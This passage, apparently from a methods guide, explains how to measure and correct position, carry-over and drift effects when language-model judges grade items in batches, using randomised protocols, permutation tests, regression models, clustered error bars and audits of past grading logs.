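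Grading the items in four different orders won't remove the effects of batching. Xie and Alanwar graded the same batches in several orders and took the majority verdict for each item. With three orders, 71–76% of the disagreements between two random sets of batches remained, and with five, 60–69% remained. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from which items share a batch, and shuffling the same 30 items can't change that. With a larger pool, it would be better to group each item with different items each time.

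Four batches are also too few to measure a position effect, because they give only four ratings at each position. Comparing the first half of the batch with the second gives 15 ratings per half from each batch. Reaching 1,300 ratings per half takes 87 batches and about 1.4 million tokens, or fewer if the analysis accounts for the repeated items.

Testing for a first-position effect takes fewer tokens with shorter batches. Detecting a five-point difference between the first item and the rest takes about 680 batches of 30, or 11 million tokens. With batches of five, it takes about 820 batches but only 3.3 million tokens.

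When cached instructions are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the fresh calls cost the equivalent of 19,500 tokens, not much more than one uncached batch, while the four shuffled batches still cost about 60,600. But according to Xie and Alanwar, the large providers cache instructions only above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so a 1,500-token rubric would qualify with some models but not others.

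### A protocol fixed in advance

An experimenter who chooses the comparison after seeing the scores can nearly always find a pattern, because a batch of 30 has 30 positions and many ways to group them. Xie and Alanwar wrote down three pass-or-fail criteria before their main runs. One required new batches to change clearly more decisions than trivial rewording did, on both student answers and star ratings. The star ratings did not meet this criterion, so they limited their claim to ambiguous tasks. Their written plan also included a flawed average over five positions, so readers can see what correcting it changed.

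Usami and colleagues made the calls in their first study in a fixed sequence, so a change in the service during the run could have looked like an effect of the test conditions. For their main study, they therefore set a random assignment before the first call and spread the conditions over twelve time blocks.

A short protocol for a new experiment could run as follows:

1. Name the main comparison and the smallest difference worth detecting, such as five points between the first and second halves of a batch. Calculate the sample size from these.
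2. Choose the items, including borderline ones, and give every batch the same number. Check that the longest batch and its verdicts fit within the model's limits.
3. Draw a separate random order for each batch and save all the prompts before making any calls. If the question is about earlier verdicts, draw those by lot too.
4. Add a fresh-call arm, and a baseline arm that repeats some batches with renamed labels.
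5. Mix the arms over time, so that a change of model affects them all.
6. Record each item's batch, place, raw reply, time and model version.
7. Decide how to treat unreadable replies, and never replace an item after seeing its verdict. Usami and colleagues declared a judge unfit for evaluation if more than 1% of its output was invalid.
8. Write the analysis program and test it on invented scores, some with a known position effect and some with none, before running it on the real ones.

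## Estimating the effects and comparing groups of items

The analysis of a randomised run can begin by subtracting each item's average score over all its batches from each of that item's scores. If an essay averages 7 and gets 6.5 when it comes twentieth, the remainder is −0.5. A plot of the average remainder at each position shows the effect of order with most of the differences between items removed.

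Shuffling each batch separately already removes the order confound, but subtracting each proposal's own average verdict also removes noise. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 21 of 30 proposals. Over 200 shuffled batches, how often one of those 21 lands at a given position varies by chance, so the raw acceptance rate there has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. After the subtraction, the remainders are all exactly zero because every verdict equals that proposal's average.

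### Reshuffling the order

Real judges are noisier, so the remainders will slope a little by chance. A randomisation test shows how large a slope chance can produce. If order has no effect on any verdict, each batch would have produced the same verdicts in any other order. The analyst can therefore calculate what other shuffles would have shown:

1. Choose one measure of drift in advance, such as the average remainder in the first half of the batch minus the average in the second half.
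2. Within each batch, deal out the positions again at random, keeping each verdict with its item and its batch.
3. Recalculate the measure, and repeat the process 10,000 times.
4. Count how many of the results, including the real one, are at least as extreme as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

The same reshuffles provide a benchmark for carry-over. Even if a judge's earlier verdicts don't influence its later ones, its acceptance rate can differ after an acceptance and after a rejection. The reshuffled batches contain the same distortions, so the analyst can directly compare the gap in the original batches with the gap in the reshuffled ones.

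In a randomisation test, the analyst may reshuffle only what the experimenter randomised. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, illustrate this with a Melbourne hospital trial that tested whether patients stayed longer after their ward lost its weekend health services. Six wards lost these services one at a time, in a random order. Reshuffling the order of the wards gave a p-value of 0.083 for the plain difference in length of stay. Reshuffling the patients' months of admission instead, which nobody had randomised, gave a p-value below 0.0001. When the analysis reshuffled the order of the wards and also allowed for differences between them, much as subtraction allows for differences between items, the p-value was 0.004.

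A grading run can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a program shuffles 30 items once and reuses that order in 200 batches. Someone testing the raw scores for a slope may reshuffle only that one order and must apply each new version to all 200 batches. Reshuffling every batch separately would treat one piece of luck as 200. (Subtracting averages would be useless here, since no item ever changes position.)

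With Williams squares, the experimenter randomly assigns items to letters, so the permutation test should redraw that assignment. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) explains that a test using a restricted set of shuffles is valid if the experimenter drew the actual order at random from that set, but may not be valid otherwise.

A small p-value indicates only that order matters, not which kind of order effect is present. Usami and colleagues give the same warning about their own tests, since a measure aimed at one factor can also respond to another. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts an opening proposal about 40 percentage points more often than an equally good later one. That difference alone would raise the average acceptance rate for the first 15 positions by 2.7 percentage points. To test for order effects in the rest of the batch, the analyst can keep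 the first item in place and reshuffle only the others.

### A model of the whole sequence

To estimate the separate effects, Li and Ding use a regression. For item *v* at position *j* of batch *t*,

log-odds of acceptance = *θ<sub>v</sub>* + *β*₁*Y*<sub>*j*−1</sub> + … + *β<sub>K</sub>Y*<sub>*j*−*K*</sub> + *γF<sub>j</sub>* + *u<sub>t</sub>*

- *θ<sub>v</sub>* is the item's quality in the eyes of this judge.
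- *Y*<sub>*j*−1</sub> is 1 if the judge accepted the previous item and 0 if it rejected it or there was none. The coefficient *β*₁ is the effect of that acceptance, and the other *β*s do the same for verdicts up to *K* places back.
- *F<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for the first item and 0 for the rest, so *γ* is the first-item effect.
- *u<sub>t</sub>* is the leniency of the batch. The model treats it as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates how wide the curve is.

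An item's *θ* is therefore its log-odds of acceptance after *K* rejections in a batch of average strictness.

Standard software for mixed models, which are regressions with random terms like *u<sub>t</sub>*, can fit this model even though it lets each verdict depend on earlier ones. The probability of a whole batch of verdicts is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The earlier verdicts are known by the time of the analysis, so they can enter the regression as ordinary predictors. The software then finds the coefficients that make the observed verdicts most likely.

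When the judge accepts an item every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's *θ* goes to infinity, so *θ* has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Li and Ding therefore add a weak prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards moderate values. This choice matters when they compare groups.

Leaving out the batch term would bias the carry-over estimate towards assimilation, because strictness varies between batches. Economists have the same problem when they ask whether having a job this year makes someone more likely to have one next year, since some people are more employable than others. In US survey data, *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) found that ignoring such lasting differences roughly doubled the estimated effect of past employment.

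An analyst can add a gradual position effect to the model, either as a slope or as a separate term for each position. The model assumes that context shifts every item's log-odds by the same amount. That assumption would not hold for a judge like GPT-4o in batches of 90, which became unable to tell good passages from bad ones late in the list. Adding a term that lets the effect of quality change with position would allow for this.

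Li and Ding's version covers only accept-or-reject verdicts. For scores from 1 to 5, they suggest modelling the chance of reaching each score instead. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a broader Bayesian framework for analysing judges, and researchers can add terms to it.

### The check on new batches

When Li and Ding checked the models on 100 new batches, 34 of the 36 frequencies of verdict pairs fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. About two would be expected to fall outside even if the models were perfect.

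A poor model can pass this kind of test if its prediction intervals are wide, but these were only 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points wide. The models also predicted all nine measures of how unpredictable each verdict was given the previous one, two or three verdicts.

However, the new batches contained the same 30 proposals, so the check shows that the model handles new orders but doesn't test it on new items. Each frequency is also averaged over the whole batch and could easily miss gradual drift. Adding a position term would test for drift more directly.

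### How much independent evidence there is

Clustering by batch and by item, which raises the number of ratings an experiment needs, also widens the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for the standard error (SE) of an average:

SE²<sub>clustered</sub> = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s̄*)(*s<sub>j</sub>* − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of scores, *s̄* is their average, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster, such as a batch. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case where each cluster holds *m* identical scores, it is √*m* times as large as it would be if clustering were ignored.

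Resampling whole clusters achieves the same without a formula. A program draws 200 batches with replacement from the original 200, so some appear several times and others not at all. It runs the entire analysis on this new set and repeats both steps a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples clusters this way.

Which units to resample depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Li and Ding resample batches, so their intervals measure how much the results would vary if the same proposals were shuffled again. A claim about other proposals requires resampling items, as Temkit does. In his content moderation task, the ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁷, but when he resampled items, the interval for the effect ran from −0.23 to +0.01 standard deviations, which includes zero.

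Temkit estimates that his 8,387 bias scores are equivalent to about 870 independent ones, allowing only for clustering by item. He chose items because scores for the same item were more strongly correlated (0.066) than scores from the same model (0.026). But each model has about 700 scores and each item only about 133, so clustering by model reduces the effective number of scores more. Allowing for both leaves the equivalent of about 300 independent scores. The figure of 870 is reasonable for conclusions about these 12 models, but 300 is a better guide for language models in general.

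When both items and batches affect the scores, each score belongs to two clusters. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no resampling method is exact for such data, but resampling items and batches separately gives intervals that are usually only slightly too wide. If the program draws an item twice and a batch three times, that item's score in that batch counts six times. Resampling items breaks up the sequence, so an analyst studying carry-over should first record each item's real predecessor beside its score.

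Double clustering can make little difference. When Xie and Alanwar allowed for shared prompts as well as shared items, the standard errors for the effect of an item's neighbours were 0.90 to 1.19 times as large as before, and the number of clearly positive estimates fell from six to five out of ten.

All these methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50. In Li and Ding's simulations with 30 batches, resampling gave the correct model a false-positive rate of 18.2% instead of the intended 5%, compared with 6.0% to 8.2% with more batches. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) presents a Bayesian model that includes the clusters directly.

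### Averages usually rank items correctly

Many developers shuffle the items, grade them in several batches and compare how often each one passes. This works well for ranking because each item appears in the same mix of positions and follows nearly the same mix of other items, so a better item should pass more often.

Li and Ding prove that, with enough batches, this method picks the best item if that item's chance of acceptance exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough margin. For 30 items and a judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficients, a lead of 2.3 percentage points suffices. The proof requires a lead because no item can follow itself, so each has slightly different predecessors. The condition is cautious because the best item has slightly weaker predecessors than its rivals, which helps it under contrast.

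The regression can still make better use of a small number of batches. In the simulated contest between six items, it raised the chance of finding the best one by about three percentage points for the judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 48.0% to 51.3% with 12 random batches, for example). The two methods did equally well for the Gemini-like judge.

### Equal mean quality, unequal acceptance

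Comparing groups is harder. Suppose a developer has two answers from prompt A and two from prompt B, and wants to know whether the answers from A are better.

| Prompt | Quality of the two answers, in log-odds | Mean quality | Chance of acceptance | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 and 0.5 | −1 | 7.6% and 62.2% | 35% |
| B | −1 and −1 | −1 | 26.9% and 26.9% | 27% |

Answers from prompts A and B have the same mean quality, but those from A are accepted more often. Raising an answer's quality from −1 to 0.5 adds 35 percentage points to its chance of acceptance, while lowering it from −1 to −2.5 removes only 19, because a chance that is already low can't fall much further. If all four answers were two units better, B would have the higher average acceptance rate, at 73% compared with 65% for A.

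Li and Ding simulated this problem with 30 items in two groups of 15. Both groups had a mean quality of −0.5, but the standard deviation was 1.27 in one and 0.11 in the other. A test comparing the average acceptance rates found a difference in 18.1% of simulated experiments with 30 batches and in 54.9% with 150. The test did worse with more data because the gap between the rates stayed the same while the noise around it shrank.

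The regression avoided this. Its standard test had a false-positive rate of 3.8–5.5%, close to the intended 5%. When one group really was better and the spreads were equal, the regression and the plain average detected the difference about equally well. The regression also worked for a judge influenced by its last three verdicts, even when the fitted model included only the last one. With 150 batches, its false-positive rate was 5.5%, compared with 70.5% for the plain average.

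### The same gap in fresh calls

Li and Ding present this as a danger of averaging verdicts from batches, but the two-prompt example involved no batch. The gap comes from the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities, so fresh calls would produce it too.

If Li and Ding's two groups were graded in fresh calls, with no sequence or batch effects, and quality followed a bell curve in each group, their average acceptance rates would be 40.6% and 37.8%. The table compares test results for this calculated 2.8-point gap with the simulated results for batches.

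| Result | Batches, 30 verdicts per item | Fresh calls, 30 per item | Batches, 150 per item | Fresh calls, 150 per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The more varied group has the higher acceptance rate | 83.1% | 82% | 98.1% | 98% |
| The test declares a difference | 18.1% | 15% | 54.9% | 54% |

The figures are almost the same. In this simulation, sequence effects contribute very little to the false positives, so switching to fresh calls would not remove the false positives. Choosing better orders does not remove them either. When Li and Ding repeated the simulation with Williams squares, the more varied group came out ahead in 98.5% of experiments with 150 batches.

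### Which average answers the question

These results are false positives if a group's quality is its mean log-odds, as Li and Ding define it, because the groups are equal by that measure. But someone who wants to know which prompt will produce more acceptable answers needs the acceptance rates, which do differ. Comparing plain averages is correct for that purpose, and more data rightly makes the conclusion more certain.

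Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Making apples from oranges* points out that the odds ratio for a treatment can change when the model includes another predictor of the outcome, even in an ideal trial of any size. The two odds ratios measure different things, so the change is not a sampling error. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) distinguishes averaging effects on the log-odds scale from comparing average probabilities. As its title suggests, the choice can change which treatment looks better.

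One advantage of mean log-odds for judges is that the difference between the groups stays the same if stricter instructions lower every item's log-odds by the same amount. The difference in acceptance rates may change, as it did with the two prompts, where A had the higher rate under the strict standard and B under the lenient one. Researchers who want a conclusion that doesn't depend on the pass mark therefore have a reason to prefer mean log-odds, though this reason usually doesn't apply to developers with a fixed pass mark.

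Order can still affect the acceptance rates themselves. A rate measured in batches of 30 includes any carry-over between items, so it may not hold for other setups. If the final system will grade each item in a fresh call, the developer should measure acceptance that way too.

### A comparison people had already made

Li and Ding also tried both methods on real data. Two statistical techniques had each produced a list of related terms from statistics papers, and human evaluators had earlier favoured the newer technique. The three judges from the main experiment graded the 15 pairs of terms unique to each list, in 160 shuffled batches. Positive numbers mean the newer technique did better.

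| Judge | Difference in acceptance rates | Difference in mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points (significant) | +2.30 (significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points (not significant) | +1.16 (significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points (significant) | −0.18 (not significant) |

Gemini accepted fewer of the newer technique's pairs. Li and Ding call this difference in acceptance rates wrong because it contradicts the human evaluation. But Gemini's assessment may differ from people's, so the human evaluation can't show which method better recovered Gemini's own assessment.

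The log-odds also depend on the prior. If a judge accepts a pair in all 160 batches, the data suggest that its log-odds are above roughly 4 but set no upper limit, so the prior largely determines the estimate. Gemini gave the same verdict every time on 60% of the pairs. Raising the log-odds of one always-accepted pair from 5 to 8 would change its group's mean by 0.2, more than Gemini's estimated difference. An analyst should repeat the fit with several priors and report how much the answer changes.

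Li and Ding resampled batches to calculate the p-value for Claude's difference in log-odds, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹². This is strong evidence that Claude would again favour the newer technique's pairs if it graded the same 30. A claim that the technique generally finds better pairs would still rest on only 15 pairs from each list, however many times the judges graded them.

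## Checking past grading runs whose order was not random

The methods in the last two sections need the items in each batch to be in random order, and in most old runs they aren't. Suppose a company graded last year's 5,000 customer service replies in the order they arrived, 25 to a batch, and now notices that scores drop from the start of each batch to the end. It probably still has the replies, so it can grade them again outside their original batches.

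### What the log must hold

How much an analyst can check later depends on what the grading program saved at the time.

| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The item's full text | Regrading it |
| Batch, place in the batch and place in the whole run | Telling a decline within batches from a decline across the run |
| The full prompt, including earlier items and scores | Seeing what could have influenced the verdict |
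| Tokens used before each verdict | Separating the effect of length from that of place |
| The raw reply | Finding verdicts that the program misread |
| Time and model version | Finding a change of judge |
| Retries and failed calls | Finding items that moved to the end of the run |
| Why the batch ended | Finding selective dropout |
| How the program or person chose the order | Judging whether order could be linked to quality |

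The audit of essay grading in *LLM Judges as Raters* is a good example to follow. It saved every request and response word for word, along with request numbers, response times and the service's technical headers. It also had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at a day boundary and at the end.

Scores depend heavily on the model version. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average strictness differed in all five, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A provider withdrew one model partway through the study. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest required about 100. A company that regularly rescores such a set in fresh calls can tell later whether its judge changed during a run.

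### Regrading a sample in fresh calls

The best check on an old run is to draw a random sample of items from every position and grade each one in a fresh call, with the same model, instructions and settings as before. Suppose the sampled items have these average scores:

| | Early places | Late places | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score in the batch | 7.8 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Fresh score | 7.7 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
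| Original minus fresh | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Fresh scores are 0.5 points lower for the late items than for the early ones, so that part of the decline is due to how the items were ordered. The batch scores fell by a further 0.3 points, which is drift. The two parts always add up to the whole decline, because each batch score equals the fresh score plus the difference between them.

Selective dropout counts as ordering here, because if long, good items rarely reached late places, the items that did will also have low fresh scores. The drift part combines the first-item and carry-over effects that Li and Ding estimate separately, any other effect of position, and any change of model during the original run. Separating these would take a new experiment, but the company doesn't need to do that to decide whether its old scores are sound.

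Differences in strictness between batches can still distort the result if lenient batches ended early. Drawing one early and one late item from each sampled batch solves this, because the batch's overall strictness then affects both items equally.

A modest sample is enough. If the difference between original and fresh scores has a standard deviation of one point, then with 100 early and 100 late items the standard error of the drift is √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14, and an estimate of 0.3 has a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.58. With 400 of each, the interval narrows to 0.16–0.44. The analyst can then subtract the drift from the decline in the full log to estimate how much of the decline comes from the way the items were ordered. This is usually more precise than using the sample's fresh scores alone, because the full log contains many more items.

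The sample of items to regrade has to be random. If the company regrades only late items that failed, their scores will tend to rise even if the judge never drifted, because some of them failed only by chance. Regrading only the items that people complained about causes the same problem.

The sample can also show whether the judge stopped telling good items from bad ones late in the batch. If it did, the judge's original scores will match the fresh scores less closely for late items than for early ones.

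### When fresh calls use a different scale

Splitting the decline this way assumes that the judge uses the scale the same way in fresh calls as in batches, except for a constant difference in scores. If every item scored one point lower in fresh calls, the fresh averages in the example would be 6.7 and 6.2, and the ordering part would still be 0.5.

A difference in spread does bias the estimate of drift. If the judge spreads its scores half as widely in fresh calls, a real decline of 0.5 in quality will look like 0.25, and the analyst will estimate the drift at 0.55 instead of 0.3. The analyst can check for this by taking items from the same place in their batches and seeing whether a one-point gap in fresh scores goes with a gap of about one point in the original scores. Each fresh score should be an average of several calls, because noise in a single call makes the gap in original scores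 look too small.

When verdicts are accept or reject, a constant shift in log-odds can look like drift because it changes the acceptance rate most for borderline items. If batching lowered every item's log-odds of acceptance by 1, the acceptance rate would fall by 7.5 percentage points for strong early items that had a 95% chance of acceptance, and by 23.1 points for late items that had a 50% chance. The analyst would find almost 16 points of drift even though position had no effect. Comparing log-odds instead of acceptance rates avoids this error.

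The judge may also treat some types of item differently in batches than alone. In an early sample of Xie and Alanwar's harmful-comment data, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of comments that targeted a race when it graded them alone, but only 35% in batches. GLM-4 flagged more of these comments in batches than alone. Suppose such comments make up 20% of early items and 60% of late ones, and Gemma-4 flags all other comments at the same rate alone and in batches. Batching would then lower the share of flagged comments by 4.6 points among early items and 13.8 points among late ones. The 9.2-point difference would look like drift, but it would come entirely from the mix of comments. Comparing early and late comments of the same type removes this error if the analyst knows which types matter.

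The fresh call should differ from the original as little as possible. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a small Qwen judge gave more positive verdicts when it checked several criteria in one call, and the size of the change depended on each criterion's position in the list. If the original prompt listed five criteria, the fresh call should list the same five in the same order.

If the original model is no longer available, a replacement can grade the whole sample. Any difference in overall strictness between the two models cancels out, but disagreements about particular kinds of item do not. If the original model graded items turn by turn, the analyst can check for such disagreements by comparing the first score in each conversation, which is effectively a fresh score, with the replacement's score for the same item.

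When the two layouts seem to differ too much, the analyst can also regrade the sampled items in new, shuffled batches of the original size. The items are then graded in batches both times, but their new positions are random. This costs more than fresh calls, and each item must appear in several batches to average out the influence of its neighbours.

### Weaker checks on the log alone

Sometimes nobody can regrade the items, perhaps because the company deleted the texts for privacy reasons. The remaining checks use only the log, and each can give misleading results.

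**Comparing features across positions.** If late items are longer than early ones or come from a different source, the order was not random. But finding no such difference doesn't show that quality was the same throughout. For example, the four features that Danziger and colleagues plotted did not include whether the prisoner had an attorney. Small samples can also hide a difference, since with 50 items at each end, a gap of almost 0.4 standard deviations can fail to reach significance.

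**Adding control variables.** A regression can compare early and late items with the same recorded features. However, Glöckner points out that a control measured in rough categories, or with error, may not remove the whole effect of the underlying factor. In the parole data, for example, crime severity was rated from 1 to 7, and two crimes with the same rating could still differ in ways that mattered to the judge.

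Suppose a judge doesn't drift, and late items are one point worse than early ones. The log contains a rough quality rating from an earlier screening. Among items in the same part of the batch, 70% of the variation in this rating reflects real quality and 30% is error. The regression will then give each point of the rating a weight of only 0.7, so the estimates will assign 0.7 points of the decline to quality and wrongly assign the other 0.3 to position. Adding more items makes the estimated position effect more precise but doesn't move it towards zero.

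Some controls cause the opposite error. If the judge writes shorter comments as it becomes stricter, controlling for comment length will remove part of the real drift from the estimate.

Scores that recover each time the program clears the context suggest drift, but selective dropout or a first-item effect can produce the same jump.

The log can help tell these apart. If batches ended after a fixed number of items, dropout is unlikely. If they ended at a token limit, the analyst should check whether opening items are unusually long. Meier and colleagues ran a similar check on the parole cases. Glöckner's explanation implies that cases at the start of a session should take longer, but Meier and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and position (0.04 minutes per place, with a standard error of 0.16). When they dropped the first three or the last three cases of each session,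 the decline became smaller but did not disappear.

A **sensitivity analysis** estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole decline. Meier and colleagues used a method by the economist Emily Oster, which is based on how much the estimate changes when recorded features enter the regression.

In a simplified version, suppose scores fall by 0.8 points from early to late places, but by only 0.6 after controlling for length and topic. These controls raise the share of score variation that the regression explains from 5% to 45%, so 40 percentage points of explained variation removed 0.2 points of the decline. If a regression with every relevant feature would explain 58.5%, or 1.3 times as much, the missing 13.5 percentage points would remove another 0.07 points at the same rate. Unrecorded features would have to be about nine times as strongly linked to position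 as the recorded ones to remove the remaining 0.6-point decline.

That reassuring figure depends heavily on the assumed maximum. If all relevant features together would explain 90% of the variation, the required strength falls from nine times to 2.7 times. Oster proposed the multiplier of 1.3 because more than 90% of the results she examined from randomised trials survived it. That multiplier may be too low for a language model judge that gives an item nearly the same score each time, because almost all the variation in its scores then comes from differences between items.

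In the parole data, the method lowered the estimated decline from 1.38 to 1.06 percentage points per place, assuming that unrecorded factors mattered as much as recorded ones. It can't show whether a stronger unrecorded factor exists. A grading run could have one if someone sorted the items by another model's quality scores and didn't save those scores, which could easily matter much more than length and topic.

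### Thirty million grades in alphabetical order

Old records are more informative when similar items went through the queue in different orders. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, used records like these to study human graders. Canvas, which universities use to collect and grade coursework, shows graders submissions in alphabetical order by surname by default and has no option to shuffle them.

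The researchers obtained about 30 million human-graded records from a large US public university, covering 2014 to 2022. They removed very small and very large assignments, pass/fail tasks, work that graders rushed through and grades for things like attendance, which left about 10 million. They grouped the grading queues by the correlation between grading order and alphabetical order of surname. More than 40% had a correlation above 0.8, which they classed as surname order, and about 20% had one between −0.2 and 0.2, which they called quasi-random. Some graders had worked from Z to A.

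The main analysis covered 4.4 million submissions in queues of 5 to 60. It compared each score with the average for the same assignment, and controlled for the grader, class size, and the student's background and academic record. The table shows how far later submissions scored below the first ten, in standard deviations.

| Place in the grader's queue | All queues | Quasi-random order | Z to A |
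|---|---|---|---|
| 11th–20th | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 31st–40th | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 51st–60th | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

Scores fell as grading went on, whether graders worked forwards or backwards through the alphabet. But "quasi-random" means only that the order was unrelated to surnames, and a grader who jumps around the list may leave thin or confusing submissions until last. The study also took each submission's position from the last time the grader changed its score, so work with a revised score counted as graded later. It controlled for characteristics of the student but not of the submission, and one control, the current term's grade average, partly depends on the grades under study. Leaving out the latest tenth of submissions reduced the largest gap across all queues from 0.21 to 0.18.

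Comparing surnames avoids much of this problem, because a grader can't change a student's initial. Compared with quasi-random order, surname order raised the scores of students with initials A–E by 0.016 standard deviations and lowered those of U–Z students by 0.017. When graders worked from Z to A, students at the end of the alphabet had the advantage. A difference in ability between the two groups can't explain both results. In quasi-random queues, U–Z students scored 0.046 standard deviations higher than A–E students with similar records. Alphabetical order therefore put slightly stronger work at the end, which would hide some of the drift in a simple plot of scores.

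The paper's text gives the surname effects as 0.16 and 0.15, ten times the values in its results table. The table's smaller values are almost certainly right. ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment* gives figures from a later draft, in points out of 100. Surname order changed scores by about 0.3 points in each direction, a gap of 0.6 points, while the first ten submissions scored about 3.5 points higher than the 50th to 60th. The surname gap is about a sixth of the position gap, as in the table.

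The surname gap also gives a rough check on the position effect. Across the whole data set, 66% of A–E submissions were among the first ten in their queue, compared with 25% of U–Z submissions. Combining the groups' positions with the estimated effect of each position predicts a gap of about 0.038 standard deviations. The actual gap when submissions were graded in surname order was 0.033. It should have been larger than the prediction, because surname order separates the groups more than the mixture of orders in the whole data set. The position estimates may therefore be too large, perhaps because graders did leave some weaker work until last.

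The study covers one university and one platform, and graders could choose not to use the default order. It also can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of contrast with earlier work. But students whose work was graded later were more likely to ask for a regrade, even after controlling for their scores, which suggests that the grading became less accurate as well as harsher.

A developer may find a similar comparison in old logs, for example if a software update changed the order of files from alphabetical to newest first. If the same kinds of item score lower when they come late under both orders, the judge is probably drifting.

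### Which check to run first

The checks that need no new calls come first, but only regrading can show directly how much of a decline is drift.

1. Look for mechanical causes in the log, such as results in the wrong order, duplicate rows, retries at the end, a change of model or batches that stopped at a token limit. Correct what you can and plot the scores again, using batches of equal length.
2. Decide how much drift would matter, for example enough to move many items across the pass mark.
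3. If the run is small, regrade all of it in fresh calls. Otherwise, regrade a random sample of early and late items, starting with about 100 of each. If the scores have serious consequences, do this even when the plot is flat, because ordering and drift can cancel out.
4. Keep the old scores if the whole interval for the drift is too small to matter and late scores still match the fresh ones as well as early scores do. Regrade the full run if the drift is clearly large enough to matter, or if late scores no longer match. If the interval includes both harmless and harmful amounts, enlarge the sample.
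5. If regrading is impossible, look for similar items in a different order, then compare features, add controls and test how strong a hidden factor would have to be. Report how much drift remains possible, but don't add points to late items.

A full regrade should include the early items too. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of harmful-comment items when grading them alone and 31% in batches. If a company regraded only the late items, one at a time, late comments would look much more harmful than early ones, creating a new position effect.
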